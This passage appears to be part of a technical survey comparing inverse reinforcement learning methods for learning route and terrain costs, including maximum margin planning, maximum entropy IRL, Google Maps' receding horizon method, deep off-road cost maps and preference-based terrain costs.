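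A missing feature can distort the costs learned for other features. Suppose ten drivers go 3 km out of their way to avoid a bog that isn't on the map, and ten drivers on another map reject a pointless detour of the same length. If distance is the only feature, the data contain ten choices of the longer route and ten of the shorter one. The likelihood is highest when the cost per km is zero. With a loss of 1, the average hinge loss is the same for any cost from zero to a third per km, and the penalty on large weights selects zero. The likelihood model treats the ten detours as independent errors, although the same bog caused all of them.

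Drivers also differ in skill. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* notes that many methods implicitly assume a single expert. A model can allow for differences in skill by giving each driver a separate temperature, so that mistakes are more probable for poor drivers. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that this isn't enough when the temperatures are fixed in advance, because enough poor drivers can always outweigh a good one.

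The proof uses a choice between two actions, such as two roads. Suppose one good driver takes the better road 99% of the time, and every poor driver always takes the worse one. Even if the model treats the good driver as ten times as sensitive to cost as each poor driver, ten poor drivers are enough to make it assign the worse road a lower cost. With the ordinary hinge loss, which counts all drivers equally, one poor driver is enough.

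Kim and colleagues avoid this kind of voting. For each demonstrator k, someone declares a limit εₖ on how far that person's behaviour falls short of the best. In terms of costs, the learner accepts only weights for which

wᵀFμₖ − min wᵀFμ ≤ εₖ for every k.

The left side is the suboptimality loss from inverse optimisation. Maximum margin planning adds up its losses over all demonstrators, so many poor drivers can outweigh a good one, but here every demonstrator's limit has to hold separately. If the good driver's limit is 0.01, the worse road can be at most about 0.01 cheaper than the better one, however many poor drivers take it. (Kim and colleagues fix the scale by making all rewards add up to 1.)

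Kim and colleagues also prove that no single demonstrator has to be nearly optimal. If the demonstrators together cover enough of the problem, truly optimal behaviour is nearly optimal under every reward function that satisfies the constraints. They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts, where each demonstrator used only the one portal it knew. They measured how far truly optimal behaviour fell short under the learned rewards. Averaged over 20 random maps, the shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a maximum entropy method, it went from 0.564 to 0.550.

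In another version, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. The shortfall ended at 0.002 for their method and 0.330 for maximum entropy. In a third test, a small language model learned to score answers to arithmetic problems from five demonstrators, each of whom used only one of five calculation tools correctly. Trained with their method, the model scored an optimal answer above one with about one error roughly 70% of the time, compared with 32% after maximum entropy training.

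These results support the idea that different people's blind spots can cancel out. A blind spot that everyone shares would remain, since 20 demonstrators who all ignored the same portal would provide no examples of its use. In the grid tests, the maximum entropy model used the same fixed temperature for every demonstrator, and a better choice might have narrowed the gap. Kim and colleagues did not test a margin method.

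In practice, the declared limits are the hardest part to supply. A limit that is too tight excludes the true costs, and one that is too loose excludes almost nothing. When nobody knows the right values, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with mild limits and tightening them while checking performance on validation data.

### Small weights as a prior

Even correct limits leave many reward functions to choose from. Kim and colleagues choose the one under which the demonstrators outperform a deliberately poor baseline policy by the most. A likelihood model also needs a way to choose among reward functions. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that neither of the two usual softmax rules removes the ambiguity.

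Lazzati and Metelli show that a uniform prior, which treats all rewards as equally likely, also favours some policies over others. At the two thickets, for example, suppose the weights for distance and brush are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Before seeing any demonstration, the learner gives the detour a 67% chance of being the better route at the first thicket and a 21% chance at the second.

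A penalty on large rewards also acts as a prior. Ng and Russell's original margin method for a known policy maximises

Σ (gap between the expert's action and the next best) − λ Σ |R(s)|,

where both sums are over states and R(s) is the reward in state s. The logarithm of a Laplacian density falls in proportion to |R|, so the second term is the log of a Laplacian prior, apart from a constant. If one treats the exponential of the first term as a likelihood, the method returns the single most probable reward function. The Laplacian has a sharp peak at zero, so it favours rewards that are exactly zero in most states.

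Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* interprets several other methods in the same way. In this interpretation, maximum entropy IRL has a uniform prior, and maximum margin planning without its loss has a Gaussian prior because it penalises squared weights. The prior is also uniform for another of Ng and Russell's algorithms, which learns from sampled trajectories and limits the size of the weights instead of penalising them.

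This reading fits margin methods only loosely. With zero weights, the expression used as the likelihood equals 1 for every route, so it sums to 3 over three routes instead of 1. The Bayesian version also omits the loss field that would rule out zero weights, so they are the most probable answer for a path planner with a Gaussian prior centred on zero.

Choi and Kim also compared the methods on simulated grids, with ten demonstrations of 50 steps each. On the smallest problem, maximum margin planning recovered the true weights with an error of 0.85, compared with 6.05 for maximum entropy IRL. Its error was lower partly because Choi and Kim drew the true weights from a Gaussian distribution, which suits a penalty on squared weights. But its policies were far worse, falling short of the expert's value by 8.9 to 16.3 across six problems, compared with 0.3 to 2.9 for maximum entropy IRL. Choi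 and Kim attribute the worse policies to the small amount of training data. Moves on the grid failed 30% of the time, so a few short demonstrations were noisy evidence of what the expert was trying to do. The expert was optimal, so suboptimal demonstrations can't explain the margin method's poor result.

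## Google Maps: the methods compared on the same routes

Choi and Kim gave each method ten short demonstrations, whereas Barnes and colleagues used Google's records of millions of trips to train maximum margin planning, Bayesian IRL and maximum entropy IRL on the same roads. Their study, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (ICLR 2024), seems to be the largest direct comparison of these methods.

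### The trips and the cost functions

The full data set has 110 million training trips and 10 million validation trips, recorded over two weeks while people navigated with Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues removed trips with loops, poor GPS readings or unusual length, then split the rest by date. The average drive was 9.7 km and crossed about 100 road segments. Each segment is a state, and each permitted turn is an action. The features include distance, speed limit, surface, road type and the travel time predicted from past traffic.

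Training on the whole world was too expensive to repeat for every method. The comparison therefore covered nine metropolitan areas, among them Cairo, Manila, Cologne and Syracuse, with 360,000 validation trips. There were three kinds of cost function:

- a linear function of the features
- a small neural network with two hidden layers of 18 units
- a separate cost correction for every road segment, with a penalty that pushes most corrections to zero

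A fourth version added the network's output to the segment corrections. All the versions started from Google's hand-tuned costs, which combine predicted travel time with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

To score a method, the researchers planned the lowest-cost route for each validation trip and counted how often it matched the driver's route exactly. They also measured overlap, the number of segments the two routes share divided by the number that appear in either. Both measures depend only on the single route a method recommends, so the margin method was not at a disadvantage for producing no probabilities. The paper calls its margin method LEARCH, but the researchers trained it with ordinary gradient descent, without boosting.

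These are the percentages of drives matched exactly:

| Training method | Linear | Segment corrections | Network | Network and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4 | 48.5 | 42.4 | 46.8 |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.2 | 49.0 | 46.2 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy IRL | 45.2 | 49.2 | 45.4 | 50.1 |

The fastest route matched 40.3% of drives, and the hand-tuned costs matched 42.7%.

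### The gap depends on the cost function

With linear costs, maximum entropy IRL beat the margin method by 2.8 points. Margin training made the hand-tuned costs slightly worse, lowering exact matches from 42.7% to 42.4% and overlap from 68.2% to 65.3%, just below the fastest route's 65.7%.

With segment corrections, the gap shrinks to 0.7 points, and the overlaps are almost equal at 70.7% and 70.9%. On 360,000 trips, a 0.7-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of validation trips, but it would make little difference to a driver. The near tie holds only for cars. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, maximum entropy IRL leads by 2.3 points with linear costs and by 1.7 with segment corrections.

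The cost function mattered more than the training method. The margin method with segment corrections matched 3.3 percentage points more drives than maximum entropy IRL with linear costs. Many of the largest corrections fix errors in the map. In Nottingham, Google's data marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is almost never closed. The hand-tuned costs therefore sent drivers on a long detour. In the trips, people drove straight through, so the learner lowered the cost of that segment. Changing the weight on a general feature to achieve this would also have affected other gated roads.

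Barnes and colleagues don't explain why the gap shrinks. It may shrink because segment corrections limit the effect of contradictory trips. A driver's odd detour changes the cost of every similar road in the region when weights are shared, but a segment correction changes only the cost of roads on that driver's route and the planner's. Adding the network to the segment corrections raised maximum entropy IRL's score by 0.9 points but lowered the margin method's by 1.7, which fits this explanation. The combined cost function can represent everything the corrections can represent alone, so the margin method's drop must come from training.

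The probabilities were sometimes poor. With segment corrections, maximum entropy IRL had an average negative log-likelihood of 26.7, compared with 4.4 for linear costs, even though it matched 4 percentage points more drives. A model can rank the best route first and still give drivers' actual routes far too little probability.

### Receding horizon inverse planning

The three methods differ in how much of a trip they treat as random. Barnes and colleagues turned this into a setting, the horizon H, in a method they call receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP). The model driver makes H random choices, favouring cheaper continuations, and then takes the lowest-cost path to the destination. In terms of costs, one training step works as follows:

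1. Run Dijkstra's algorithm to get V₀(s), the lowest cost from every segment s to the destination.
2. For h = 1 to H, compute Qₕ(s, a) = c(s, a) + Vₕ₋₁(s′) and Vₕ(s) = −log Σ exp(−Qₕ(s, a)), where s′ is the next segment and the sum is over the available turns.
3. Place the model driver at each segment of the demonstrated route. For H turns, the driver chooses turn a with probability proportional to exp(−Q_H(s, a)), then follows the lowest-cost path. Add up the expected visits to every segment.
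4. Repeat this with the real driver's next turn in place of the model's first choice, leaving H − 1 random turns.
5. Lower the cost of segments that have more visits in step 4 than in step 3, and raise the cost of those that have fewer.

When H = 0, nothing is random. If the loss field has already been subtracted from the costs, the visits from successive segments cancel, leaving only the demonstration and the single best plan, and the update is the same as in maximum margin planning. H = 1 gives Bayesian IRL with the action model from the Pittsburgh comparison, in a version that searches for the single most probable cost function. An infinite horizon gives maximum entropy IRL.

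The horizon also determines how the model counts overlapping routes. In the Pittsburgh comparison, two of the three equally good routes share their first road. With H = 1, half the trips take the shared road. H = 2 includes the fork at the end of that road, so each route gets a third. If the fork came 20 junctions later, it would lie beyond a horizon of H = 10 at the start of the trip, and the model would again treat the two routes as one option. Treating distant forks this way seems closer to how people choose than either extreme. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) compares it to planning the next hour in detail and the next five years only roughly.

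Setting H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Step 2 takes much of the training time because the original maximum entropy algorithm starts from the destination alone and its information spreads by one segment per round. Starting it from Dijkstra's costs instead made it 16% faster with no loss of accuracy.

RHIP was only slightly more accurate than the other probabilistic methods. With the combined cost function, it matched 50.3% of drives, compared with 50.1% for maximum entropy IRL and 49.9% for Bayesian IRL. Nearly all of the improvement over the margin method therefore comes from modeling the first turn as random. The action model also accounted for most of the improvement on the Pittsburgh taxi routes.

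### Why the sum over routes can become infinite

A road network with loops has infinitely many routes between two places, and the partition function Z is the sum of their weights. The sum is finite only if, as routes get longer, their weights shrink faster than their number grows.

Suppose every junction in a large street grid offers three ways onward, each with a cost of c. There are 3ⁿ ways to drive n blocks, each with a weight of e^(−cn), so their total weight is (3e^(−c))ⁿ. At c = 1.2, 3e^(−c) is about 0.90, and the sum over all route lengths converges. At c = 1, it is about 1.10, so the total weight grows with each extra block and the sum diverges. The model driver then never stops driving, even though every block has a positive cost.

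For a real map, one can build a matrix with the entry exp(−c(s, s′)) for each permitted move between segments, leaving out the destination. Barnes and colleagues prove that the training loss is finite if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1. The eigenvalue takes a lot of computation to find, but it can't exceed the largest row sum, so it is enough to check that the entries for the onward moves from each segment add up to less than 1. They also prove that, for linear costs, the weight vectors that give a finite loss form a convex set, so any mixture of two of them also gives a finite loss.

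In Google's training runs, the loss jumped when costs came close to zero. The researchers controlled this by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules.

Transport researchers have the same difficulty with recursive logit, a model of drivers choosing one road after another. Under certain assumptions, it gives routes the same probabilities as maximum entropy IRL (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*). *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models* (2025) confirms that the sum is always finite on networks without loops. As another remedy, Tran, Mai and Hoang (2025, *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis*) excluded unrealistic routes by setting limits such as a travel-time deadline, and found that this made estimation more stable on networks with loops.

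Maximum margin planning avoids the problem because it uses only the lowest-cost route, which never contains a loop when costs are positive. The costs must remain positive after the method subtracts the loss field. RHIP with a finite horizon and Bayesian IRL also avoid the problem because they branch a limited number of times before switching to the lowest-cost path.

### How much the comparison can settle

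Google's way of keeping those costs positive may have hurt the margin method. The researchers tried margins of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, each with a "fixed bias" 0.001 larger than the margin. They don't explain the bias, but it is probably a constant cost added to every segment before the loss is subtracted. If so, it penalises routes with many segments. At a margin of 0.2, a driver's route of 120 segments would cost about 4 more than a rival of 100 segments, just because the map divides its roads more finely. A linear cost function would have to distort its shared weights to compensate. That could explain some of the margin method's poor results with linear costs, and the fault would lie in the set-up rather than in margins generally.

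Barnes and colleagues attribute the margin method's decline in popularity to its lack of robustness to real-world noise. The data do contain a lot of apparent noise, partly because the predicted travel times didn't account for that day's traffic jams. But the study didn't vary the amount of noise. It also didn't test a softened margin, which would have shown whether the loss field or the single competing plan was responsible.

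The differences among the probabilistic methods are much less certain than their lead over the margin method. RHIP beat the next best method by 0.23 points for cars (p = 0.051) and 0.18 points for two-wheelers (p = 0.122). The paper reports both differences as significant, but it sets its threshold at 0.122, the p-value of the weaker result. The test treats the methods' scores as independent although they come from the same trips, which probably makes the p-values too high. On the other hand, RHIP had an extra setting to tune, with horizons of 2, 10 and 100, and the test ignores variation between training runs. RHIP's overlap was not significantly better.

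The improvement over hand tuning is much larger. A worldwide version of RHIP with 360 million parameters matched 49.6% of drives, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned costs, a relative gain of about 16%. It took 1.4 GPU-years of computing time. The paper also reports a 24% gain for two-wheelers, but this seems to come from the nine test areas, because worldwide data for two-wheelers were unavailable. Barnes mentions improvements in live experiments with users but gives no figures.

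Nobody outside Google can check these results because privacy rules prevent the company from releasing the trips. The trips also come from people who were using the app's directions, so some of the apparent preferences may be Google's earlier recommendations. In their 2026 review, Tran and colleagues warn that a learned reward may reflect congestion or a platform's selection of routes instead of a stable preference. If drivers copied the app's suggestions, every method that starts from Google's existing costs would benefit, so the meaning of the learned costs is more doubtful than the ranking of the methods.

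### Comparisons from 2026

Later studies address parts of this comparison but do not include a margin method. Kim, Kang and Sohn (2026), in *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories*, trained a neural network through a shortest-path solver on 131,792 trips in Seoul. Their program runs the solver twice with the same random noise, once on the current costs and once on costs adjusted to bring the route closer to the driver's, and learns from the difference between the results. Like maximum margin planning, this method needs only single best routes, without summing over all possible routes.

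The new method's routes had an average overlap of 0.67 with the drivers' routes. Recursive logit reached 0.42, and adversarial IRL, which trains a reward against a classifier that tries to tell real trips from generated ones, reached 0.45. The new method returned one route per trip, while the other two methods sampled 30 and were scored on the closest one. This scoring favours the other two, but randomly sampled routes can include detours, and the lowest-cost route under the same learned costs might have scored higher. The new method also had information about each driver's past driving style and the land use around each end of the trip. Its lead is therefore weak evidence that training through a planner itself helps, although it shows that a method built on single best routes can do well on noisy human data.

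Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested the idea of a limited horizon more directly in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, using a model whose planning depth changes with the situation. They recorded 52 people crossing a simulated road and used existing data from 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. On held-out episodes, their model predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for adversarial IRL with an unlimited horizon. Some of that gain may come from mixing four policies, which makes the model more flexible than a single policy would. The result still agrees with Google's finding that a model in which people look a few steps ahead can predict their behavior better than one in which they consider every possible future.

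## Off-road cost maps learned with deep networks

On Crusher, engineers designed the terrain features, and training compared each demonstration with the best plan on a loss-augmented map. Off-road researchers have since largely replaced the hand-made features with neural networks. They have also replaced the margin objective with likelihood-based training, differentiation through a planner, or training without a planner.

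### Deep maximum entropy cost maps

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the linear cost function of maximum entropy IRL with a convolutional network. The maximum entropy gradient compares the demonstration's visits with the model driver's expected visits, and a program can make that comparison cell by cell. If c(x) is the cost of cell x and θ stands for the network's parameters, the gradient of the negative log-likelihood is

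Σ (demonstration's visits to x − expected visits to x) ∂c(x)/∂θ,

where the sum is over all cells. Planning supplies the first factor, and backpropagation, the usual way of computing derivatives in a network, supplies the second. The Deep LEARCH program that Hengel tested makes the same kind of correction, but uses the visits of one loss-augmented plan in place of the expected visits.

The first tests were on simulated grids. In one, each cell was red or blue, and a cell's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in the 3×3 block centred on it were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. A linear function of the nine colours can't represent this rule, but the network learned it, even though 30% of the demonstrators' actions were random. It needed more demonstrations when it had to learn the neighbourhood from the raw colours.

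The same group moved to real driving with *Watch This* (2016), which used more than 25,000 short drives cut from over 120 km of recordings made with a modified golf cart on the walkways and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes. The only hand-made features left were three laser statistics per cell: mean height, variance in height, and whether the scanners could see the cell. The researchers compared the network with a hand-made cost function that treated a large height variance as an obstacle. When the network's threshold was set so that neither method accepted a test path leading to a collision, the hand-made function wrongly rejected 44% of the paths people had driven, and the best network rejected 21%. A tilt of about one degree in one scanner raised these figures to 97% and 53%.

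The maps were less reliable away from the driven paths, because the gradient is zero wherever neither the demonstrator nor the model driver goes. A wall that both avoid from the start therefore contributes almost nothing to training. To address this, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, first trained the network to reproduce a hand-made cost function over the whole map, then refined it on the drives. This reduced the average distance between predicted and driven paths by about a sixth.

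Calculating expected visits also requires a regular grid and a short list of moves between neighbouring cells, because the calculation covers every route on the grid. The implementation used for comparison in *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) sweeps over the map as many times as the map has cells. On a 100 by 100 grid, that would be 100 million cell updates for one map in one training step. A model driver that steps from cell to cell can turn on the spot, a mismatch with real driving that Crusher's team had also met when training with Field D*.

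### Vehicle motion and risk

Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation*, replaced the sum over grid routes with simulated drives. Their vehicle was a full-size all-terrain vehicle with a laser scanner. One training step works as follows:

1. Take 7.5 seconds of a person's driving, and treat its last position as the goal.
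2. Compute a cost map from the laser data at the start of that window.
3. Simulate 2,048 sequences of steering and throttle commands with a model of the vehicle, giving more weight to drives with lower cost, and repeat this ten times to concentrate on good drives.
4. Add up the weighted visits of the simulated drives to each cell, subtract them from the person's visits, and pass the difference back through the network.

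Every simulated drive respects the vehicle's turning limits, and a step takes about 0.3 seconds, compared with 0.9 and 2 seconds for two earlier grid-based methods. The drawback is a short horizon, and ground that no simulated drive reaches still gets no correction. However, setting the goal only a few seconds ahead removes some of the driver's arbitrary choices, such as passing a tree on the left when the right is just as good. Triest and colleagues cite *Learning to Search* for this problem.

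They trained 16 networks instead of one, because networks that fit the same drives can predict different costs for unfamiliar ground. For each cell, the planner can average all 16 costs, only the highest few (a cautious setting), or only the lowest few (a bold one). Suppose 14 networks give tall grass a cost of 1 and two give it 5. The average is 1.5, so the vehicle crosses 10 cells of grass at a total cost of 15 instead of following 20 cells of trail at a total cost of 20. If the planner averages only the two highest costs, crossing the grass costs 50, and the vehicle stays on the trail. On the test course, cautious settings made the vehicle avoid moderately high grass, and bold ones sent it through taller grass.

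The deep network predicted held-out drives only slightly better than a linear function of the same inputs, which were 12 hand-designed measures of the laser points in each cell, such as slope and roughness. The best network had an average error of 1.794, compared with 1.847 for the linear function. Triest and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but with three training runs of each, a simple test on the two averages gives a p-value of about 0.12. A map that only marked tall objects as obstacles did much worse, with an error of 3.220. However, the linear functions lacked useful disagreement with one another, since changing the risk setting hardly altered their maps.

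On a 1.6 km course, the safety driver had to intervene 7 times with the obstacle map and 3 or 4 times with the learned maps. With counts this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Passing derivatives through the planner

Routes planned on overhead maps can run for hundreds of metres, much farther than a 7.5-second simulation covers. *Trailblazer* (Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) trained a network for such maps with Neural A*, a version of A* that can pass derivatives back to the costs. Ordinary A* repeatedly expands the most promising cell on its list. A tiny change in cost usually doesn't change that choice, so the derivative is zero. Neural A* makes the same hard choice during the search, but computes derivatives as if it had made a smooth choice that spreads some weight over the other cells on the list.

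The training loss is the average difference between the cells the search expanded and the cells on the driven path, so a search that finds exactly the driven path still has a loss if it expanded other cells. The reported test loss of 0.0213 is hard to interpret. If the average is over the whole map, a 150-cell path on a 100 by 100 grid covers 1.5% of the cells, and an empty prediction would have a loss of 0.015. The paper gives no figures for its field tests in North Carolina.

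This method works only with a planner that someone has rewritten to be differentiable, whereas maximum margin planning can use the robot's existing one.

This system also relies on hand-made knowledge. A second network, trained on labelled aerial photographs, sorts the ground into five classes ordered by risk, and the cost network receives these classes with height, slope and laser intensity. Viswanath and colleagues think Crusher's 2008 overhead system lost information by skipping this kind of feature extraction. In a small test by Silver and colleagues, however, learning worked better without a classifier.

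### Driven traces without a planner

The same research group dropped the planner from training a year later. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 km of GPS traces that drivers had uploaded to OpenStreetMap, a public map project. The traces cross 299 scenes covering about 1,244 km², and two thirds of the distance lies more than 5 m from any mapped road or trail. For each scene, the network receives a satellite image, the mapped roads, and height, slope and intensity from aerial laser scans.

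The network has two outputs. The first predicts which cells a driver would cross between a given start and goal. The second gives every cell a traversability score T between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the goal, and the planner uses 1 − T as the cost.

The first output learns from driven cells, which count as positive, and all other cells, which count as unlabelled. Calling the unlabelled cells negative would penalise the network for recognising good ground that nobody happened to drive on. The loss therefore estimates how much of the penalty comes from such cells and subtracts it:

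πR⁺ + |R_U − πR_P|.

π is the share of cells that truly belong to the positive class, and R⁺ is the average penalty on driven cells for scoring too low. R_U is the average penalty on unlabelled cells for scoring too high, and R_P is the same penalty on driven cells. Suppose π is 20%, and the network scores every positive cell 0.9 and every other cell 0.1. R_U is then 0.54, most of which comes from positive cells that the network scored correctly. Subtracting πR_P, which is 0.46, leaves 0.08 for the negative cells. The correction assumes that driven cells are typical of all positive cells, which is doubtful where people prefer the easiest ground.

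The second output, which the planner uses, has different targets, set at 1 on mapped roads and 0.75 on driven traces. Everywhere on the map, further targets derived from the laser data favour bright returns, gentle slopes and smooth changes in height. The slope target, for example, falls from 1 on level ground to 0.5 at 30 degrees. These terms have at most 4% of the weight of the path loss, which affects this output only through the layers the two outputs share.

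### How close the routes came to human ones

Viswanath and colleagues tested the maps on 356 driven paths, averaging 412 m, in 20 scenes that the network had not seen. For each path, the planner proposed four routes, and they kept the one closest to the driven path. The distance in the table is the Fréchet distance, the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk one path and a dog the other without either turning back. The cost ratio is the planned route's average cost per cell divided by the driven path's.

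| Cost map | Distance to human path (m) | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Height alone | 108.4 | 0.85 |
| Trailblazer | 91.6 | 0.71 |
| Satellite image classified from a written prompt | 77.5 | 0.23 |
| Hand-designed geometry, tuned for each site | 68.4 | 0.78 |
| New network | 61.3 | 0.93 |

The new network's routes were closer to the human path than those from a tuned weighted sum of slope, ruggedness and similar features on 62.5% of the paths. The network is much more convenient because it uses the same weights at every site, but its routes are only 10% closer. Both methods' routes are still far from the human path where the gap is widest, even when the best of four is chosen afterwards. Trailblazer's result doesn't show that differentiable planners are worse, because it also had a different network and different training data. The cost ratio can't rank the methods either, because a map with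 the same cost everywhere would score a perfect 1, for the same reason that any demonstration is optimal under zero weights.

In the field, a wheeled robot drove four routes twice, once with waypoints from the learned map and once with only its local planner. With the map, operators intervened 2 times and the robot's total distance was 5.5% longer than a human operator's. Without it, they intervened 14 times and the distance was 13.9% longer. On one route without the map, the robot couldn't detect the flat ground behind an embankment, so it climbed the slope and came dangerously close to a lake. These runs show the benefit of having an overhead map but not of learning one, since the robot never drove with the tuned geometric map. On Crusher's second course, even the engineered map had provided most of the benefit.

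### What a driven trace reveals about cost

Viswanath and colleagues also trained versions of the network without some of the losses. They found 73 cases where two routes joined the same endpoints, one with many overlapping traces and one with few. Both routes were passable, so a map that captures preferences should give the popular one a higher traversability score. The table gives the difference in average score.

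| Targets for the score that the planner uses | Gap |
|---|---|
| None (path loss on the other output only) | 0.019 |
| Driven traces and mapped roads | 0.035 |
| Laser-derived targets | 0.124 |
| All of these | 0.200 |
| All of these, with the path loss on the same output | 0.094 |

They conclude from the first row that path data alone are not enough, but no loss acts on the traversability score in that version, so a gap near zero is almost guaranteed. The second row is a better test. Its gap is also small, because all its targets are high and a map that gave every cell a score close to 1 would nearly satisfy them. The table lacks the most informative version, which would apply the path loss directly to the traversability score and use no laser targets.

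Even so, the result is consistent with what this kind of training learns from a demonstration. A driven route is evidence that the ground was passable and that the driver chose it over other routes to the same place. Maximum margin planning learns from the detour around the thicket that brush must have a higher cost than grass. If only driven cells have targets, the grass gets a high score and the brush gets no target. The evidence against brush then has to come from another source, which here is the laser-derived targets.

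The second kind of evidence calls for caution because the traces come from unknown vehicles, and the program cuts them into pieces of 200 m to 1.5 km whose endpoints may not have been the drivers' goals. Someone touring the desert for fun is not looking for the lowest-cost route between two arbitrary points. Viswanath and colleagues argue that methods which model a particular driver don't suit such data. They also object that planning during training needs a manageable state space or a differentiable planner. LEARCH doesn't need a differentiable planner, but it plans in every round of training. It also looks for costs that make each driven route the lowest-cost path between its endpoints, so arbitrary endpoints could distort the costs it learns.

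Without route comparisons, though, the traces don't determine how long a detour the planner should take. With all the targets, popular routes scored 0.980 on average and the alternatives 0.780, so their costs per cell are 0.02 and 0.22. Unless the planner adds a separate penalty for distance, it will take a detour up to 11 times as long to stay on popular ground. With the laser targets alone, the scores were 0.905 and 0.781, and the ratio was only 2.3. A change of 0.075 in one score therefore makes the longest acceptable detour almost five times as long, although the demonstrations did not specify the ratio. The trainer who marked costs by hand in the 2006 tests had the same difficulty.

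### Ranking terrain instead of driving over it

A user can also state preferences directly. Mao, Warnell and colleagues (2025), in *Terrain Costmap Generation via Scaled Preference Conditioning*, describe SPACER, a network that takes an overhead image and a short list of comparisons. For each comparison, the user clicks on two patches of ground, says which is better for the robot, and gives the preference a strength α from 0 to 1. The network produces a cost map that fits the list. To change the robot's priorities, the user edits the list, whereas Crusher's team had to draw new routes and train again.

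SPACER links strength to cost through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons:

(α + 1)/2 = 1/(1 + exp(−(cost of worse patch − cost of better patch))).

Solving for the difference in cost gives log((1 + α)/(1 − α)), which is 0 for α = 0, about 1.1 for α = 0.5 and about 2.9 for α = 0.9. Mao and colleagues trained the network on artificial images assembled from pictures of 12 kinds of ground with randomly assigned costs.

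They then planned routes on aerial maps of seven places and measured how much more these routes cost than the best possible ones under the true preferences. SPACER had the lowest excess cost in five of the seven. Its predecessor, which uses only the order of the preferences, did better in the other two, with excess costs of 6.8 against 25.5 and 7.7 against 16.2. The researchers set the true costs themselves, so the test doesn't show whether people can state the strengths of their preferences consistently. They also rescaled each cost map to match the highest and lowest true costs, which a real user would not know.

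That rescaling hides a problem that LittleDog's footstep corrections also had, which is that comparisons determine only differences in cost. If grass and gravel differ by 1.1, their costs could be 0.1 and 1.2, or 1 and 2.1. The robot would accept a grass detour 12 times as long as the gravel in the first case and about twice as long in the second. For LittleDog, Kolter and colleagues fixed this by adding a demonstrated body path. The two lines of research are directly connected, since Mao and colleagues list a 2010 paper on rough-terrain walking by Zucker, Bagnell and others among the closest earlier work.

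### LEARCH in work from 2025 and 2026

LEARCH now appears in this literature mostly as a citation. Trailblazer discusses the 2008 overhead system as previous work, and the 2026 traversability paper cites LEARCH as an early method with simple models. Neither paper tests it, so it remains unknown how a modern network trained with loss-augmented A* would perform on the same traces.

*Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (Sivaprakasam, Triest and colleagues, 2026) also cites *Learning to Search* and addresses a weakness of demonstrations that LEARCH shares. At a fork where both branches are good, a demonstrated drive takes only one. If LEARCH's planner picks the other, training raises the cost of good ground. Sivaprakasam and colleagues instead build a traversability map of the whole site from satellite images and the vehicle's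 own experience, plan routes on it to goals in every direction, and use all of these routes to train a camera-based network. They report improvements of more than 10% over existing methods in several offline tests. For comparison, they trained a version on human drives alone, using a loss that pushes the demonstrated direction to score above the others, which is close to a margin over directions instead of routes.

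*Learning Autonomy* (2025) describes an off-road planner trained on 5 to 10 minutes of human driving. The planner computes features for each candidate trajectory without building a global map.

Other researchers question whether terrain has a cost independent of how the vehicle is driven. A steep slope that is safe at walking pace may tip the vehicle over at speed, so its cost depends on the controller. Alavilli, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation*, replaced the explicit cost map with a trained controller's value function, which estimates how well the controller will handle the ground ahead. Over 64 simulated routes, sharp vertical jolts fell from 387 with a standard planner to 23. The controller was trained by reinforcement learning on a reward with terms for progress, damage, vertical acceleration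 and jerk, so engineers still choose the weights that trade off rough ground against progress.
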